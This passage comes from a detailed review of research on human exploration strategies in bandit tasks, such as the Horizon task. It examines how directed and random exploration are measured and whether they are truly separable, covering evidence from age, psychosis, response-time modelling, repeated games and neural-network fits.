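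The stimulation and drug experiments affected different strategies, which would be hard to explain if both strategies depended on a single, easily disrupted system. But the experiments tested only 25 and 22 people, respectively, and the drug result is less convincing.

### Age and psychotic illness

Comparisons between groups cannot show what causes a difference, but they can include more people. Somerville, Sasse and colleagues (2017) tested 149 people aged 12 to 28 in *Charting the expansion of strategic exploratory behavior during adolescence*. Directed exploration emerged during adolescence and then stayed level into early adulthood, while random exploration was similar at all ages. The age difference in directed exploration arose partly because adolescents valued immediate reward over new information. Robert Wilson, one of the researchers, suggested to Medical Xpress (2017) that the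 prefrontal cortex, which develops through adolescence, might be involved. That would fit the stimulation result, but he added that the study had no direct evidence for it.

Other studies describe young people as more random than adults. In *The structure and development of explore exploit decision making* (2024), younger participants' decisions were less strategic but more exploratory and flexible. *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* describes adolescents as relying more on random strategies than adults do. These findings could be consistent with those of Somerville and colleagues, because the random exploration score counts only the increase in variability from short to long games. Adolescents could choose more variably than adults in both types of game and still have the same score.

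Random exploration also includes more than one strategy. One is value-free random exploration, in which people choose without regard to what the options are worth. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* found that this strategy changes between childhood and adolescence, and attributes the strategy to noradrenaline. Random exploration may also change later in life, since *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* reports less of it in older adults.

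*Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration* compared 108 people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder with 33 healthy volunteers. The patients' choices of the less-known machine increased less with the horizon than the volunteers' did (F(1,139) = 6.41, p = 0.012). The patients' choices were more variable overall, but the increase in variability with the horizon did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.40).

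Much of the difference came from 23 patients (21%) who almost never chose the less-known machine, even when it had clearly paid better. Only two volunteers behaved this way. The 23 patients did well in equal games, and in those games they chose the worse machine more often when the game was long (t(22) = 4.53, p < 0.001). This response to the horizon makes it unlikely that they had simply misunderstood the task.

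These patients seem to show random exploration without directed exploration, but the researchers singled them out because these patients chose the less-known machine less than a quarter of the time at both horizons, so their directed score could not be large. A strong dislike of the unknown could also have hidden a weaker interest in information. Among the other participants, the evidence that patients and volunteers differ in directed exploration is less clear. The paper reports two tests of this difference, one significant (p = 0.013) and one not (p = 0.059).

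Within the patient group, the two scores also correlated with different measures. Patients with more severe positive symptoms, such as delusions and hallucinations, tended to have higher random exploration scores (a rank correlation of 0.39), but their directed scores were almost unrelated to these symptoms (0.03). Estimated IQ correlated more with directed exploration (0.23) than with random exploration (0.03). However, the researchers examined dozens of correlations, so some would look notable by chance. The correlation between symptoms and random exploration was also weaker when they used the fitted model, at about 0.20 in equal games and close to zero in unequal ones.

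### When the difference comes from the short games

All these comparisons assume that subtracting the short-game result removes people's attitudes to uncertainty. The version of the task with gains and losses described above supports this assumption. Losses made the less-known machine more attractive (the probability of this effect was 99.8% in short games and 88% in long ones), but the increase in its attractiveness from short to long games did not differ detectably between gains and losses (F = 0.39, p = 0.54). Overall decision noise did not differ detectably either (p = 0.30).

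But the study had only 34 players, so it could have missed a difference of nearly half a standard deviation in directed exploration. Two studies of individual differences are harder to interpret, because the trait they measured was related to choices mainly in the short games.

The first test is the discounting study of 82 students by Sadeghiyeh and colleagues, described above. More impatient students showed less directed exploration (r = −0.30, p = 0.007), but impatience was unrelated to random exploration (r = 0.04). More impatient students also chose the less-known machine more often in short games (r = 0.35) but not in long ones (r = −0.01). If impatience only reduced the value of information, patient and impatient students should have differed in the long games.

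Sadeghiyeh and colleagues suggest that impatient people also like risk, which would attract them to the less-known machine in both kinds of game. In long games, a weaker interest in information would cancel this attraction. If so, the subtraction revealed a real difference in exploration. Alternatively, the impatient students may have favoured the uncertain machine only when they had a single choice, and been no less interested in information than anyone else. The study did not measure attitudes to risk, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

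Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern with anxiety and depression in 416 participants, mostly students, who each played 80 games. People with lower directed exploration scores reported more depression and more anxiety at the time of testing. The data were 16.6 times more probable under a model that included the link with depression than under one without it, and 7.6 times more probable for anxiety. Both links were small, with correlations of about −0.15, so directed exploration accounted for about 2% of the variation in symptoms. The links also came largely from the short games, where people with more symptoms had a higher information bonus (r = 0.11 for depression and 0.14 for anxiety, compared with −0.08 and −0.04 in long games).

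Smith and colleagues interpret this as a drive to reduce uncertainty even when the information is useless. Such a drive is quite different from the failure to explore that a low directed score seems to indicate. Once they accounted for the bonus in short games, a lower bonus in long games helped predict depression but added almost nothing to the prediction of anxiety.

Their results on reflective thinking are better evidence that directed exploration is a strategy of its own. Participants took two tests of whether they stop to reason instead of accepting the first answer that comes to mind. Higher scores were weakly associated with a larger bonus in long games, where information was useful (r = 0.16 and 0.17), but had no clear relation to the bonus in short games. Neither test predicted random exploration, although people with higher scores made less noisy choices at both horizons.

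### What a missing effect can show

In several of these studies, the evidence that the two strategies are separate is a statistically significant effect on directed exploration and a non-significant effect on random exploration. This evidence is weak unless the two effects also differ significantly from each other, because a non-significant result may mean either that there was no effect or that the study was too small to detect one.

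The ranges below are rough 95% confidence intervals for the size of each effect, estimated from the published statistics. For the first two studies, a positive number for random exploration means a change in whichever direction the researchers observed.

| Study | Unit | Effect on directed exploration | Effect on random exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zajkowski and colleagues, frontopolar stimulation | Standard deviations | 0.45 (0.03 to 0.86) | 0.22 (−0.19 to 0.64) |
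| *Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration* | Standard deviations | 0.50 (0.11 to 0.90) | 0.17 (−0.23 to 0.56) |
| Sadeghiyeh and colleagues, discounting | Correlation | −0.30 (−0.49 to −0.09) | 0.04 (−0.18 to 0.25) |

In the first two studies, the range for random exploration includes an effect as large as the one on directed exploration, so the results do not rule out equal effects on both. The discounting study gives stronger evidence of a difference because its two correlations differ significantly (p is about 0.03 if the two scores are themselves uncorrelated), but the correlation with directed exploration came from the short games.

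Smith and colleagues have the strongest case that random exploration is unrelated to symptoms. Their sample gave them about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.165. Their Bayesian analysis, which could weigh evidence for no relationship, favoured models in which random exploration did not predict symptoms.

Measurement error adds to the uncertainty because it makes real effects look smaller. If the random exploration score is less reliable than the directed one, a cause that affects both strategies equally could appear to affect only directed exploration. However, the results on atomoxetine and psychotic symptoms indicate that the random score is sensitive to some factors. A later section discusses the reliability of both scores.

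In five of the six studies that looked for a selective effect, directed exploration changed or differed and random exploration did not. Each study examined a different cause or trait, so none directly replicates another. They are also not fully independent, because Wilson, the first author of the 2014 paper, was an author of all six. The evidence that directed exploration can vary on its own is fairly good, though individual results are fragile. The evidence that random exploration can vary on its own is much weaker and comes mainly from 22 people whose response to a drug was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

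## Is random exploration really random?

Decision noise is the variation in choices left after the logistic model accounts for average reward, information and side preference. If a player follows a rule that the model leaves out, the resulting variation counts as noise. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* gives the example of a diner who avoids a favourite restaurant whenever an ex-partner is there. The diner follows a strict rule but looks erratic to an observer who doesn't know about the ex.

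The same could happen in the Horizon task. Suppose a player ignores the averages and always picks the machine with the higher latest payoff. In equal games, the gap between the latest payoffs is ΔR plus an unrelated amount with a standard deviation of 8 points. An analyst who looked only at ΔR would see the player choose a machine with an 8-point lead 84% of the time, and would estimate a decision noise of about 4.7 points. If the player used this rule only in long games and always took the higher average in short ones, the estimated noise would rise from zero in short games to 4.7 in long ones. The player would get a high random exploration score even though none of the choices were random. A language model at temperature zero, the setting at which it gives its most probable answer, can also appear noisy for the same reason.

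*Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis* warns of the same problem in research on patients, where high decision noise can mean that the researchers fitted the wrong model to people who were using a simple heuristic. Response times help explain how choices become more variable in long games. Researchers have tested whether hidden rules cause this variability by repeating games without telling the players, and by replacing the logistic model with neural networks that can learn more complicated rules.

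### Evidence from response times

The drift-diffusion model treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. A running total starts at zero if the player has no initial leaning. At each moment, it changes by a steady amount, called the drift, plus a random fluctuation. The player chooses machine A when the total reaches an upper threshold, and machine B when it reaches a lower threshold at the same distance from zero. The response time is the time the total takes to reach a threshold, plus a fixed time for seeing the screen and pressing the key.

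In a simple version for the Horizon task, the drift is k · ΔR, where ΔR is A's observed average minus B's. The signal-to-noise ratio k measures how strongly each point of reward pushes the decision, relative to the random fluctuations. If a is the distance from zero to either threshold, the probability of choosing A is

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp[−2akΔR])

This is the logistic model with a decision noise of σ = 1/(2ak). Halving either k or a doubles the noise, so choices alone cannot show which of them has changed. Response times can, because the average decision time is

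T = a/(kΔR) · tanh(akΔR)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. When ΔR is zero, the time is a².

The table compares two ways of doubling the noise from 4 points to 8. The values are invented, and the times leave out seeing the screen and pressing the key.

| Lead of the better-looking machine | Short game | Long game, k halved | Long game, a halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50%, 0.49 s | 50%, 0.49 s | 50%, 0.12 s |
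| 8 points | 88%, 0.37 s | 73%, 0.45 s | 73%, 0.11 s |
| 20 points | 99%, 0.19 s | 92%, 0.33 s | 92%, 0.08 s |

The chance of choosing the better-looking machine is the same in both long-game columns. But a player who responds less to reward takes longer to decide, unless the machines are tied, while a player with a lower threshold decides faster.

In *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021) fitted a fuller version of this model to data from 46 young adults, some of them from the 2014 experiment. Participants took about 0.4 seconds on most forced trials but about 0.7 seconds on the first free choice, which suggests they decided then. They were slower when the two averages were close. They were generally slower in long games than in short ones, as expected if k falls.

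In the fitted model, k was about 0.645 times as large in long games as in short games, and the threshold was about 0.933 times as large. Both changes were statistically significant, but the fall in k alone would raise decision noise by 55%, and the fall in the threshold alone would raise it by only 7%.

Together these changes predict that noise would rise by about 66%, but in the logistic model it more than doubled. One possible reason is that the simple formula leaves out the starting point. Feng and colleagues found that reward also shifted the starting point towards one machine, and did so less in long games. Another possible reason is that the typical ratios for a group need not multiply exactly. Even so, the signal-to-noise ratio clearly changed more than the threshold.

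This result only partly addresses whether people are simply less careful when they can correct a mistake later. If they settled for less evidence before choosing, the threshold would fall, but a lower threshold accounts for little of the extra noise. They could also pay less attention to the payoffs, which would lower k. Response times cannot distinguish this inattention from deliberately giving reward less weight.

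A fall in k also affects the directed exploration score. The logistic model expresses the information bonus in points of reward, so the bonus is the effect of information on the drift divided by the effect of one point of reward. If k falls to 0.645 times its original value, a bonus of 4 points becomes 6.2 points even if the player's interest in information stays the same. Feng and colleagues found that the effect of information on the drift also increased (t(45) = 6.55, p < 0.001), so directed exploration was more than a side effect of the fall in k, but the change in the bonus combines the stronger effect of information with the weaker effect of reward.

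The drift-diffusion model cannot show whether the noise is truly random, because it assumes random fluctuations. It also assumes that the drift depends on the average payoffs. If players followed the latest payoffs instead, the link between ΔR and their choices would weaken, which could wrongly appear in the model as a lower signal-to-noise ratio.

### Why older adults show less random exploration

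In *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025) applied the model to 157 older and 141 younger adults. The two groups had similar decision noise in short games, but the older adults' noise increased less in long ones. In the younger adults, the signal-to-noise ratio again fell a lot and the threshold fell less.

The older adults had a higher threshold than the younger adults at both horizons and did not lower it in long games. Their signal-to-noise ratio was lower than the younger adults' in short games but similar in long ones, so it fell less as the horizon grew. The two groups therefore had similar noise in short games even though they decided differently. The older adults got less information from the payoffs at each moment but waited for more evidence before choosing. Overall, they picked the better machine about as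 often as the younger adults (76.3% and 75.1% of the time).

Phelps and colleagues calculated that if the older adults had the younger adults' threshold but kept their own signal-to-noise ratio, their decision noise would be 18.5% higher in short games and 29.4% higher in long ones. For a hypothetical older adult, noise of 4 points in short games and 6 in long ones would become about 4.7 and 7.8. The random exploration score, which is the difference between the two, would increase from 2 points to about 3.

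Much of this effect would come from the higher noise in long games, but part of it comes from how the score is calculated. Subtracting short-game noise removes carelessness that adds the same amount at both horizons, but not a factor that multiplies the noise at both. A person who is cautious in every game can therefore have a lower random exploration score even if their noise rises by the same proportion as other people's between short and long games. The threshold explains part of the age difference, as the paper's title suggests, but the smaller change in the signal-to-noise ratio also contributes.

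### Playing the same game twice

A direct way to look for hidden rules is to give players the same problem twice. If a fixed rule based on the payoffs determines their choices, they should choose the same machine both times. Wang and Wilson (2026) tested this with 80 students at the University of Arizona. They excluded 15 who did not perform clearly better than chance, but including them did not change the main results.

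The remaining 65 students played about 154 games each, including about 65 repeated pairs. Both games in a pair had the same forced choices and payoffs, in the same order. The researchers did not tell the students about the repeats, and separated the two games in each pair by several minutes to make the repeats hard to notice.

If the noise is purely random and a player chooses the lower-average machine with probability q, the two choices will differ with probability

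2q(1 − q)

For example, a player who randomly chooses the worse-looking machine 30% of the time should make different choices in 42% of pairs. The imaginary player who goes by the latest payoff would make the same choice both times in every pair, even if those choices looked noisy in the logistic model.

The calculation must account for how hard each game is. Suppose q is 10% in half the games and 50% in the rest. Using the average q of 30%, we would expect inconsistent choices in 42% of pairs, but the correct figure is 34%. An analyst who used only the average would think the player was unusually consistent and infer a hidden rule. Wang and Wilson avoided this by calculating the expected inconsistency separately for each reward difference and information condition.

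The students were less consistent in long games than in short ones, in both unequal games (t(64) = 5.41, p < 0.001) and equal games (t(64) = 6.26, p < 0.001). A hidden rule based only on the current game's payoffs therefore cannot explain all the extra variability. But at both horizons and in both information conditions, the students were more consistent than purely random noise would make them, so some of the variability attributed to noise in the standard model was a repeatable response to the game.

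Wang and Wilson split decision noise into a component that is the same in both games of a pair and a component that changes between them. The component that stayed the same accounted for about 14% of the variance (95% interval, 5% to 29%), and the component that changed accounted for the other 86%.

Both figures depend partly on how well the model separates the components. When the researchers simulated players with known amounts of each kind of noise, the model recovered the changing component accurately but underestimated the standard deviation of the recurring one by about 32%. A rough correction would raise the recurring share from 14% to about 26%. The interval is wide enough that the true share could also be below 14%, although the paper describes that figure as a lower bound.

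The remaining variability may not be random either. A student might look longer at one machine, become bored or respond to something that happened in an earlier game. These influences could follow strict rules, but they would differ between the two games of a pair, so the method would count them as random.

An earlier experiment with repeated trials found a larger recurring share. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) showed people sequences of tilted patterns and asked which of two or three categories each sequence came from. Repeatable biases accounted for 33% of the departures from ideal choices with two categories and 37% with three. However, these figures include every repeatable departure from the ideal, whereas Wang and Wilson had already removed the effects of the information bonus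 and side preference. The recurring share in the Horizon task would probably be larger if it included these effects.

### Weaker reward or harder thinking?

Both kinds of noise increased in long games. The standard deviation of the non-recurring component rose by about 7.1 points and that of the recurring component by about 2.6 points, but in relative terms the increases were similar. Wang and Wilson take this as a sign that both had the same cause, a weaker response to reward. Suppose a player compares the machines using

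w · ΔR + recurring noise + changing noise

where w is the weight on reward. Only the sign of the total determines the choice, so dividing everything by w makes no difference to behaviour. It gives

ΔR + recurring noise/w + changing noise/w

If w halves, both kinds of noise appear to double, although neither has changed. An increase in randomness alone would not change the recurring component.

This supports the signal-to-noise account and also suggests that the signal falls, not that the noise rises. But the argument holds only if the recurring component stays the same when the player gives less weight to reward. That might not be true if the component comes from a distorted reading of the payoffs, such as giving too much weight to the latest one. A player who cared less about payoffs in general would then respond less to the distortion too.

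The results of Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest that task difficulty is another possible cause. When they made their task harder by increasing the number of categories from two to three, participants' choices departed further from the ideal ones, but the repeatable and unrepeatable parts of that departure kept roughly the same proportions. Participants had no later choices in which to use new information, so exploration could not explain the increase.

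Long games in the Horizon task are also harder, because working out the best first choice requires thinking about later ones. Wang and Wilson acknowledge that errors in this calculation could increase with the horizon. In that case, the extra variability would come from mistakes in planning rather than from an attempt to explore. In equal games, the best choice is the machine with the higher average even when the horizon is long, but players may not realise this and try to plan anyway. The standard score would be the same whether the variability came from planning errors or from exploration.

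### Neural networks in place of the logistic model

Researchers can use repeated games to detect a rule but not to identify it, and only if the rule depends on the current game. Luo and colleagues instead tried to identify rules by training neural networks on 169,376 games played by 1,392 participants. Each network predicted the first free choice from the four forced choices, their payoffs, the horizon and the information condition. Unlike the logistic model, the networks could learn to use the order of the payoffs or give extra weight to the latest one.

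The researchers trained several kinds of network on 80% of the data, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested them on the remaining 10%. If hidden rules caused the extra variability in long games, the networks should have improved on the logistic model more in long games than in short ones, narrowing the gap in accuracy between the two horizons.

The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly, averaged across networks. The gaps are in percentage points, and some differ slightly from the differences between the displayed accuracies because of rounding.

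| Analysis | Networks: horizon 1 | Networks: horizon 6 | Gap | Logistic: horizon 1 | Logistic: horizon 6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, without identity | 81.1 | 73.1 | 8.0 | 80.7 | 73.2 | 7.5 |
| Individual, with identity | 81.9 | 75.9 | 6.0 | 79.9 | 73.7 | 6.1 |
| First game only | 82.8 | 75.3 | 7.5 | 88.1 | 76.7 | 11.3 |
| With earlier games | 78.4 | 73.0 | 5.4 | 79.9 | 73.7 | 6.1 |

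In the pooled analysis, which treated everyone as one typical player, the networks did barely better than the logistic model at either horizon. This is good evidence against a simple rule that most people share and use only in long games. If most players had switched to following the latest payoff, for example, the networks should have learned the pattern.

Giving the networks each participant's identity raised their accuracy by 0.8 percentage points in short games and 2.8 points in long ones. Some of the pooled gap therefore came from differences between people, which matter more in long games. But the logistic model's gap also shrank when the researchers fitted it to each person separately. The networks were more accurate than those individual fits by 2.0 points in short games and 2.2 in long ones, so their greater flexibility barely narrowed the gap.

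The networks could still have missed rules that were unique to one person. The average participant played about 122 games, which left fewer than 100 for training, divided between the two horizons. A network can learn a common habit from thousands of people, but it has much less evidence about an unusual one. Repeated games avoid this problem because a researcher can see that a player made the same choice twice without knowing the rule behind it.

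The first-game analysis tested whether the gap appears before players have had time to develop a strategy. It is much less precise than the other analyses because each participant has only one first game. If the researchers again tested the networks on 10% of the games, there were about 70 test games at each horizon, and the 7.5-point gap would have a standard error of about 7 points. Averaging several networks does little to reduce this uncertainty because they all predict the same choices. The small sample may also explain why the logistic model appeared to do better than the networks.

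The final row shows networks that could carry information from one game to the next. They were less accurate than the networks that used only the current game and the player's identity, and they gave little weight to earlier games. But the information they carried forward came only from forced trials, so they could not learn, for example, that a player avoided the left machine after regretting a free choice of it. The result is therefore evidence against some effects of earlier games, but it does not test the effects of players' own free choices in those games.

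### How much better the networks fitted

Accuracy records only whether a model favoured the correct machine, so a prediction of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. Luo and colleagues also used McFadden's pseudo-R², which takes account of the probabilities. It is

1 − L/L₀

where L is the average of −log(probability given to the actual choice), and L₀ is the same average for a model that knows only how often people choose the right-hand machine. A score of 0 means that a model does no better than this simple guess, and a score of 1 means that it predicts every choice with certainty.

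The logistic model scored 0.217, and the networks given each player's identity scored between 0.312 and 0.385. These scores mean that the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the actual choice was about 58% for the logistic model and about 65% for the best network.

This gain looks large compared with the increase in accuracy of about 2 percentage points. The networks may have found real patterns that changed the predicted probabilities without changing which machine was more likely to be chosen. But part of the gain could come from poor individual fits of the logistic model. With few games per person, fitting the model to each person separately can produce overconfident predictions, which pseudo-R² penalises heavily. Consistent with this explanation, the individual fits were slightly less accurate in short games than a single fit to everyone.

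The pseudo-R² scores also combine short and long games, so they show that the networks described choices better overall, but not whether the networks explained more of the extra variability in long games. Separate pseudo-R² scores for each horizon would have tested this more sensitively than accuracy does.

Luo and colleagues then predicted all six free choices in long games. Their accuracy rose as the game went on, as it should if people explore early and exploit later. It remained below the short-game level even at the last choice, when exploration no longer has any use. People were not necessarily still exploring, because during testing the network used its own earlier predictions in place of the player's actual choices, so its inputs did not fully reflect what the player had learned by the end.

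The paper's title, *Random Exploration is Random*, is stronger than its evidence. In the discussion, Luo and colleagues write that the remaining gap "does not by itself establish irreducible stochasticity", meaning randomness that no further information could remove. They had no measurements of where people looked, how they moved, or whether they were alert or bored, so a rule that depended on any of these would still look like chance. Their results support the narrower conclusion that the logistic model is less likely to have missed an obvious pattern in the payoffs.

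### Choices near indifference

Long-game choices could also be less predictable because more of them are between options that seem about equally good. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of studies in which people chose twice between the same two gambles. People changed their choice about 25% of the time when the gambles had similar expected values. In two other studies, where one gamble was clearly better, choices were inconsistent only about 2% and 5% of the time.

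The forced trials produce the same range of reward differences at both horizons, so near-ties in points are no more common in long games than in short ones. But in unequal games, an information bonus of 8 points moves the indifference point from a tie to a ΔR of −8, where the less-known machine is 8 points behind.

This shift makes little difference. With the payoffs of the 2014 experiment, ΔR falls within 4 points of zero in about 14.7% of unequal games and within 4 points of −8 in about 14.0%, so close calls would be slightly rarer with the bonus than without it. The information bonus does not affect choices in equal games, yet decision noise still rises with the horizon in those games. A shift in the indifference point is therefore unlikely to explain the gap in accuracy, although separate results for equal and unequal games would test this better.

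The machines could still seem more alike to the player in long games. A lead of 8 points is large when the only remaining choice will earn about 50 points, but small when six choices will earn about 300. If people judge the lead against what they expect to earn in the rest of the game, their preference for the better machine will be weaker in long games, even when ΔR is the same. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, but it would produce the weaker response to reward that Feng and colleagues inferred and the slower decisions they observed. Choices would then vary more in long games without the decision process becoming more random.

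## Other ways to measure exploration, and whether they agree

If directed and random exploration are lasting traits, a person who scores high on the Horizon task should score high again a month later and on other tasks that measure the same strategies. Three other tasks are common in this research. "Random exploration" refers to different quantities in their models, so their scores could disagree even without measurement error.

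### Gershman's two-armed bandit

The psychologist Samuel Gershman designed a bandit task without forced trials. In the version used in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration* (Gershman and Tzovaras, 2018), 116 people each played 30 games of ten trials online. Each game had two new slot machines. Their average payouts came from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, so a machine could take points away.

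Each machine is labeled safe (S) or risky (R). A safe machine pays the same amount every time, while a risky machine's payoffs vary around its average with a standard deviation of 4 points. The labels are random, and the instructions explain that they do not show which machine is better. A player learns exactly what a safe machine pays after one play, but stays uncertain about a risky one for longer.

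The analyst works out what an ideal learner would believe after each payoff, using a method called a Kalman filter. For each machine, the learner has an estimate Q of the average and an uncertainty u, which is the standard deviation of its belief. At the start, Q is 0 and u is 10. After a payoff r from a machine whose payoffs have a standard deviation of e, the learner calculates

k = u²/(u² + e²)

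and then replaces Q with Q + k(r − Q) and u² with (1 − k)u². If a risky machine first pays 6 points, k is 0.86, the estimate rises to 5.2 and the uncertainty falls to 3.7. A second payoff lowers the uncertainty to 2.7.

Three quantities then predict the next choice:

V = Q₁ − Q₂

RU = u₁ − u₂

TU = √(u₁² + u₂²)

V is the difference in value, RU the relative uncertainty and TU the total uncertainty. A player with an uncertainty bonus adds c·u to the value of each machine. If the comparison also contains bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of s, the player chooses machine 1 when V + c·RU plus the noise is above zero. The probability of this is

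P(1) = Φ((V + c·RU)/s)

where Φ is again the area under the standard bell curve. The choice curve crosses 50% at V = −c·RU, so relative uncertainty moves the curve sideways. Its steepness depends only on s.

Under Thompson sampling, the difference between the player's two random draws has a mean of V and a standard deviation of TU, so

P(1) = Φ(V/TU)

This curve always crosses 50% at V = 0, but it becomes flatter as total uncertainty grows.

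Suppose a player has tried each machine once. The uncertainty is 3.7 points for a risky machine and almost zero for a safe one. The table shows how often each kind of player would choose machine 1, with c = 1 and s = 4 for the player with the bonus. The first letter is the label of machine 1.

| Game | Bonus: V = −4 | Bonus: V = 0 | Bonus: V = 4 | Thompson: V = −4 | Thompson: V = 0 | Thompson: V = 4 |
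|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS | 47% | 82% | 97% | 14% | 50% | 86% |
| SR | 3% | 18% | 53% | 14% | 50% | 86% |
| RR | 16% | 50% | 84% | 22% | 50% | 78% |
| SS | 16% | 50% | 84% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Comparing RS with SR games therefore tests for a bonus, and comparing RR with SS games tests for Thompson sampling. To measure both at once, Gershman fits the equation

P(1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

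The weight w₂ is the directed exploration score, and w₃ is the random exploration score. The weight w₁ measures how strongly value affects choices regardless of uncertainty.

Gershman and Tzovaras found that the choice curve shifted between RS and SR games (F(1,34752) = 40.46, p < 0.001) and that its slope differed between SS and RR games (F(1,34752) = 71.65, p < 0.001). *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (Tomov, Truong and colleagues, 2020) found the same shift in 31 people, but weaker evidence for the change in slope (p = 0.07).

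Adding V/TU, the term for Thompson sampling, improved the fit only a little. In Gershman and Tzovaras's data, the pseudo-R² was 0.245 for value alone, 0.317 with relative uncertainty added, and 0.332 with V/TU added as well. Part of the reason may be the scale of V/TU. After one play of each machine, a lead of 4 points gives a V/TU of about 0.8 in an RR game but about 900 in an SS game, because the model sets the variance of a safe machine's payoffs to 0.00001. The model uses a single weight, w₃, for both kinds of game, so w₃ mostly reflects how much more consistent people become when they know exactly what both machines pay.

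Random labels prevent uncertainty from being correlated with low value, which is one purpose of the forced trials in the Horizon task. But Gershman's task has no short games as a baseline, so a player who favours the risky machine simply because they enjoy gambling will get a high directed exploration score.

### The four-armed drifting bandit

The task that Daw and colleagues introduced in 2006 has four slot machines whose averages change from trial to trial, so a player has to keep checking the machines that used to be worse. In the version used by Witte and colleagues, each person makes 200 choices in a single long game. Payoffs have a standard deviation of 4 points, and each machine's average m changes after every trial to

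0.9836m + 0.0164 · 50 + d

where d is a new random number with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.8. The averages wander, but they tend to return towards 50.

The analyst again uses a Kalman filter. After each choice, the filter updates the chosen machine's estimate and uncertainty as in Gershman's task. Between trials, it moves every machine's estimate slightly towards 50 and changes the squared uncertainty from u² to 0.9836²u² + 2.8². With these settings, the uncertainty about a machine that the player chooses every time levels off at about 3.9 points. If the player then stops choosing it, the uncertainty reaches about 8.6 points ten trials after the last play.

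The probability of choosing machine i is

P(i) = exp[(Qᵢ + φuᵢ)/σ] / Σⱼ exp[(Qⱼ + φuⱼ)/σ]

where φ is the weight on uncertainty and σ the decision noise. The analyst looks for the values of φ and σ that make the person's actual choices most probable. A positive φ indicates directed exploration, and a larger σ indicates more random exploration.

Daw and colleagues found that softmax fitted their 14 participants' choices better than the epsilon-greedy rule did. They counted a choice as exploration if the player picked a machine without the highest estimated value, which happened in 1,515 of the 4,161 choices (36%). This definition includes deliberate checks on a neglected machine, but also slips of the finger and choices that looked best to a player whose estimates differed from the model's.

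In interviews, 11 of the 14 participants said they sometimes tried the machines to find out which was currently best, yet the fitted uncertainty bonus (φ) was negligible. In Witte and colleagues' data, φ was negative at both test sessions (−0.41 and −0.47), so people avoided uncertain machines. Simulated players earned considerably more when they sought uncertainty, so avoiding it lost people points.

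A habit of repeating the last choice could also produce a negative φ, since the machine a player has just chosen is usually the one they know most about. An analyst whose model doesn't account for repetition can therefore mistake habit for a dislike of the unknown. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* compared eight models of this task, some with a separate bonus for repetition.

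### Choosing without regard to value

Softmax and Thompson sampling rarely choose very bad options, whereas value-free random exploration gives every option the same chance of being chosen. Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Dissociating different forms of random exploration* that people also use this third strategy, which they called "tabula rasa" exploration at the time.

Their task extends the Horizon task to three options. The player picks apples from trees and tries to get large ones, with either one pick or six. Before choosing, the player sees some apples that have already come from the trees. There are four types of tree, and three of them appear in each game:

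| Tree | Apples shown | Average apple size |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | From a bell curve around 5.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 or 2 above or below tree A |
| C | 0 | 1 or 2 above or below tree A or B |
| D | 1 | 1 below the worst of the others |

Apple sizes are whole numbers from 2 to 10 and vary around their tree's average with a standard deviation of 0.8. Trees A and B reproduce the Horizon task's choice between a better-known and a less-known option. Tree C tests whether people are drawn to something entirely new. Tree D is a poor choice for reward, and the player has already seen an apple from it, so people who often choose it may be ignoring value.

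The model gives each tree a softmax probability, which can include bonuses for uncertainty and novelty, and then mixes in completely random choices:

P(tree) = (1 − ε) · P_softmax(tree) + ε/3

If ε is 0.12, for example, the player ignores all the evidence in 12% of choices. These choices are split evenly among the three trees, so each tree gets 4% of all choices this way.

In the first experiment, with 60 people, the best model included ε, but the evidence that ε rose with the horizon was borderline (p = 0.052). Dubois and Hauser (2022) tested this again with 580 people in *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity*. The paper was a registered report, which means a journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. Choices of the low-value tree rose from 3.9% in short games to 5.0% in long games, and ε rose from 0.099 to 0.134 (both p < 0.001). Choices of the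 new tree rose much more, from 36.8% to 46.1%.

As the study predicted, people with higher ε scored higher on questionnaires about impulsivity and symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). With 580 people, even a correlation of about 0.08 would be statistically significant, so the links may be weak. The predictions also concerned the level of ε, not its increase with the horizon, and ε in short games, where exploring is useless, was already about three quarters of its level in long games. The link with impulsivity could therefore mean that impulsive people explore more in this way, or that they answer more carelessly in every game.

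There is some evidence that value-free exploration has its own biological basis. Dubois and Hauser report that their group's earlier drug study, *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, found that only this strategy was sensitive to noradrenaline, and that it was not sensitive to dopamine. The usual model of the Horizon task has no ε, so it would count such choices as decision noise. Suppose a player has a σ of 4 points at both horizons but also chooses completely at random in 13.4% of long games. In long games, this player would pick a machine with an 8-point lead 83% of the time, as if σ were 5, and a machine with a 20-point lead 93% of the time, as if σ were nearly 8. The player's random exploration score would be positive even though σ was the same at both horizons.

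### Four meanings of "random exploration"

In the Horizon task, random exploration is the increase in noise from short to long games. In Gershman's task it is the increase in noise with total uncertainty, and in the drifting bandit it is the overall amount of noise. Dubois and colleagues' ε is the rate at which people choose without regard to value. The table shows what the four measures would ideally record for some invented players.

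| Player | Horizon task: rise in σ | Gershman: w₃ | Drifting bandit: σ | Three-option task: ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally noisy in every choice | Zero | Zero | High | Zero |
| Uses Thompson sampling | Zero | High | Varies with uncertainty | Zero |
| Noisier when more choices remain | High | Possibly high | High at first | Zero |
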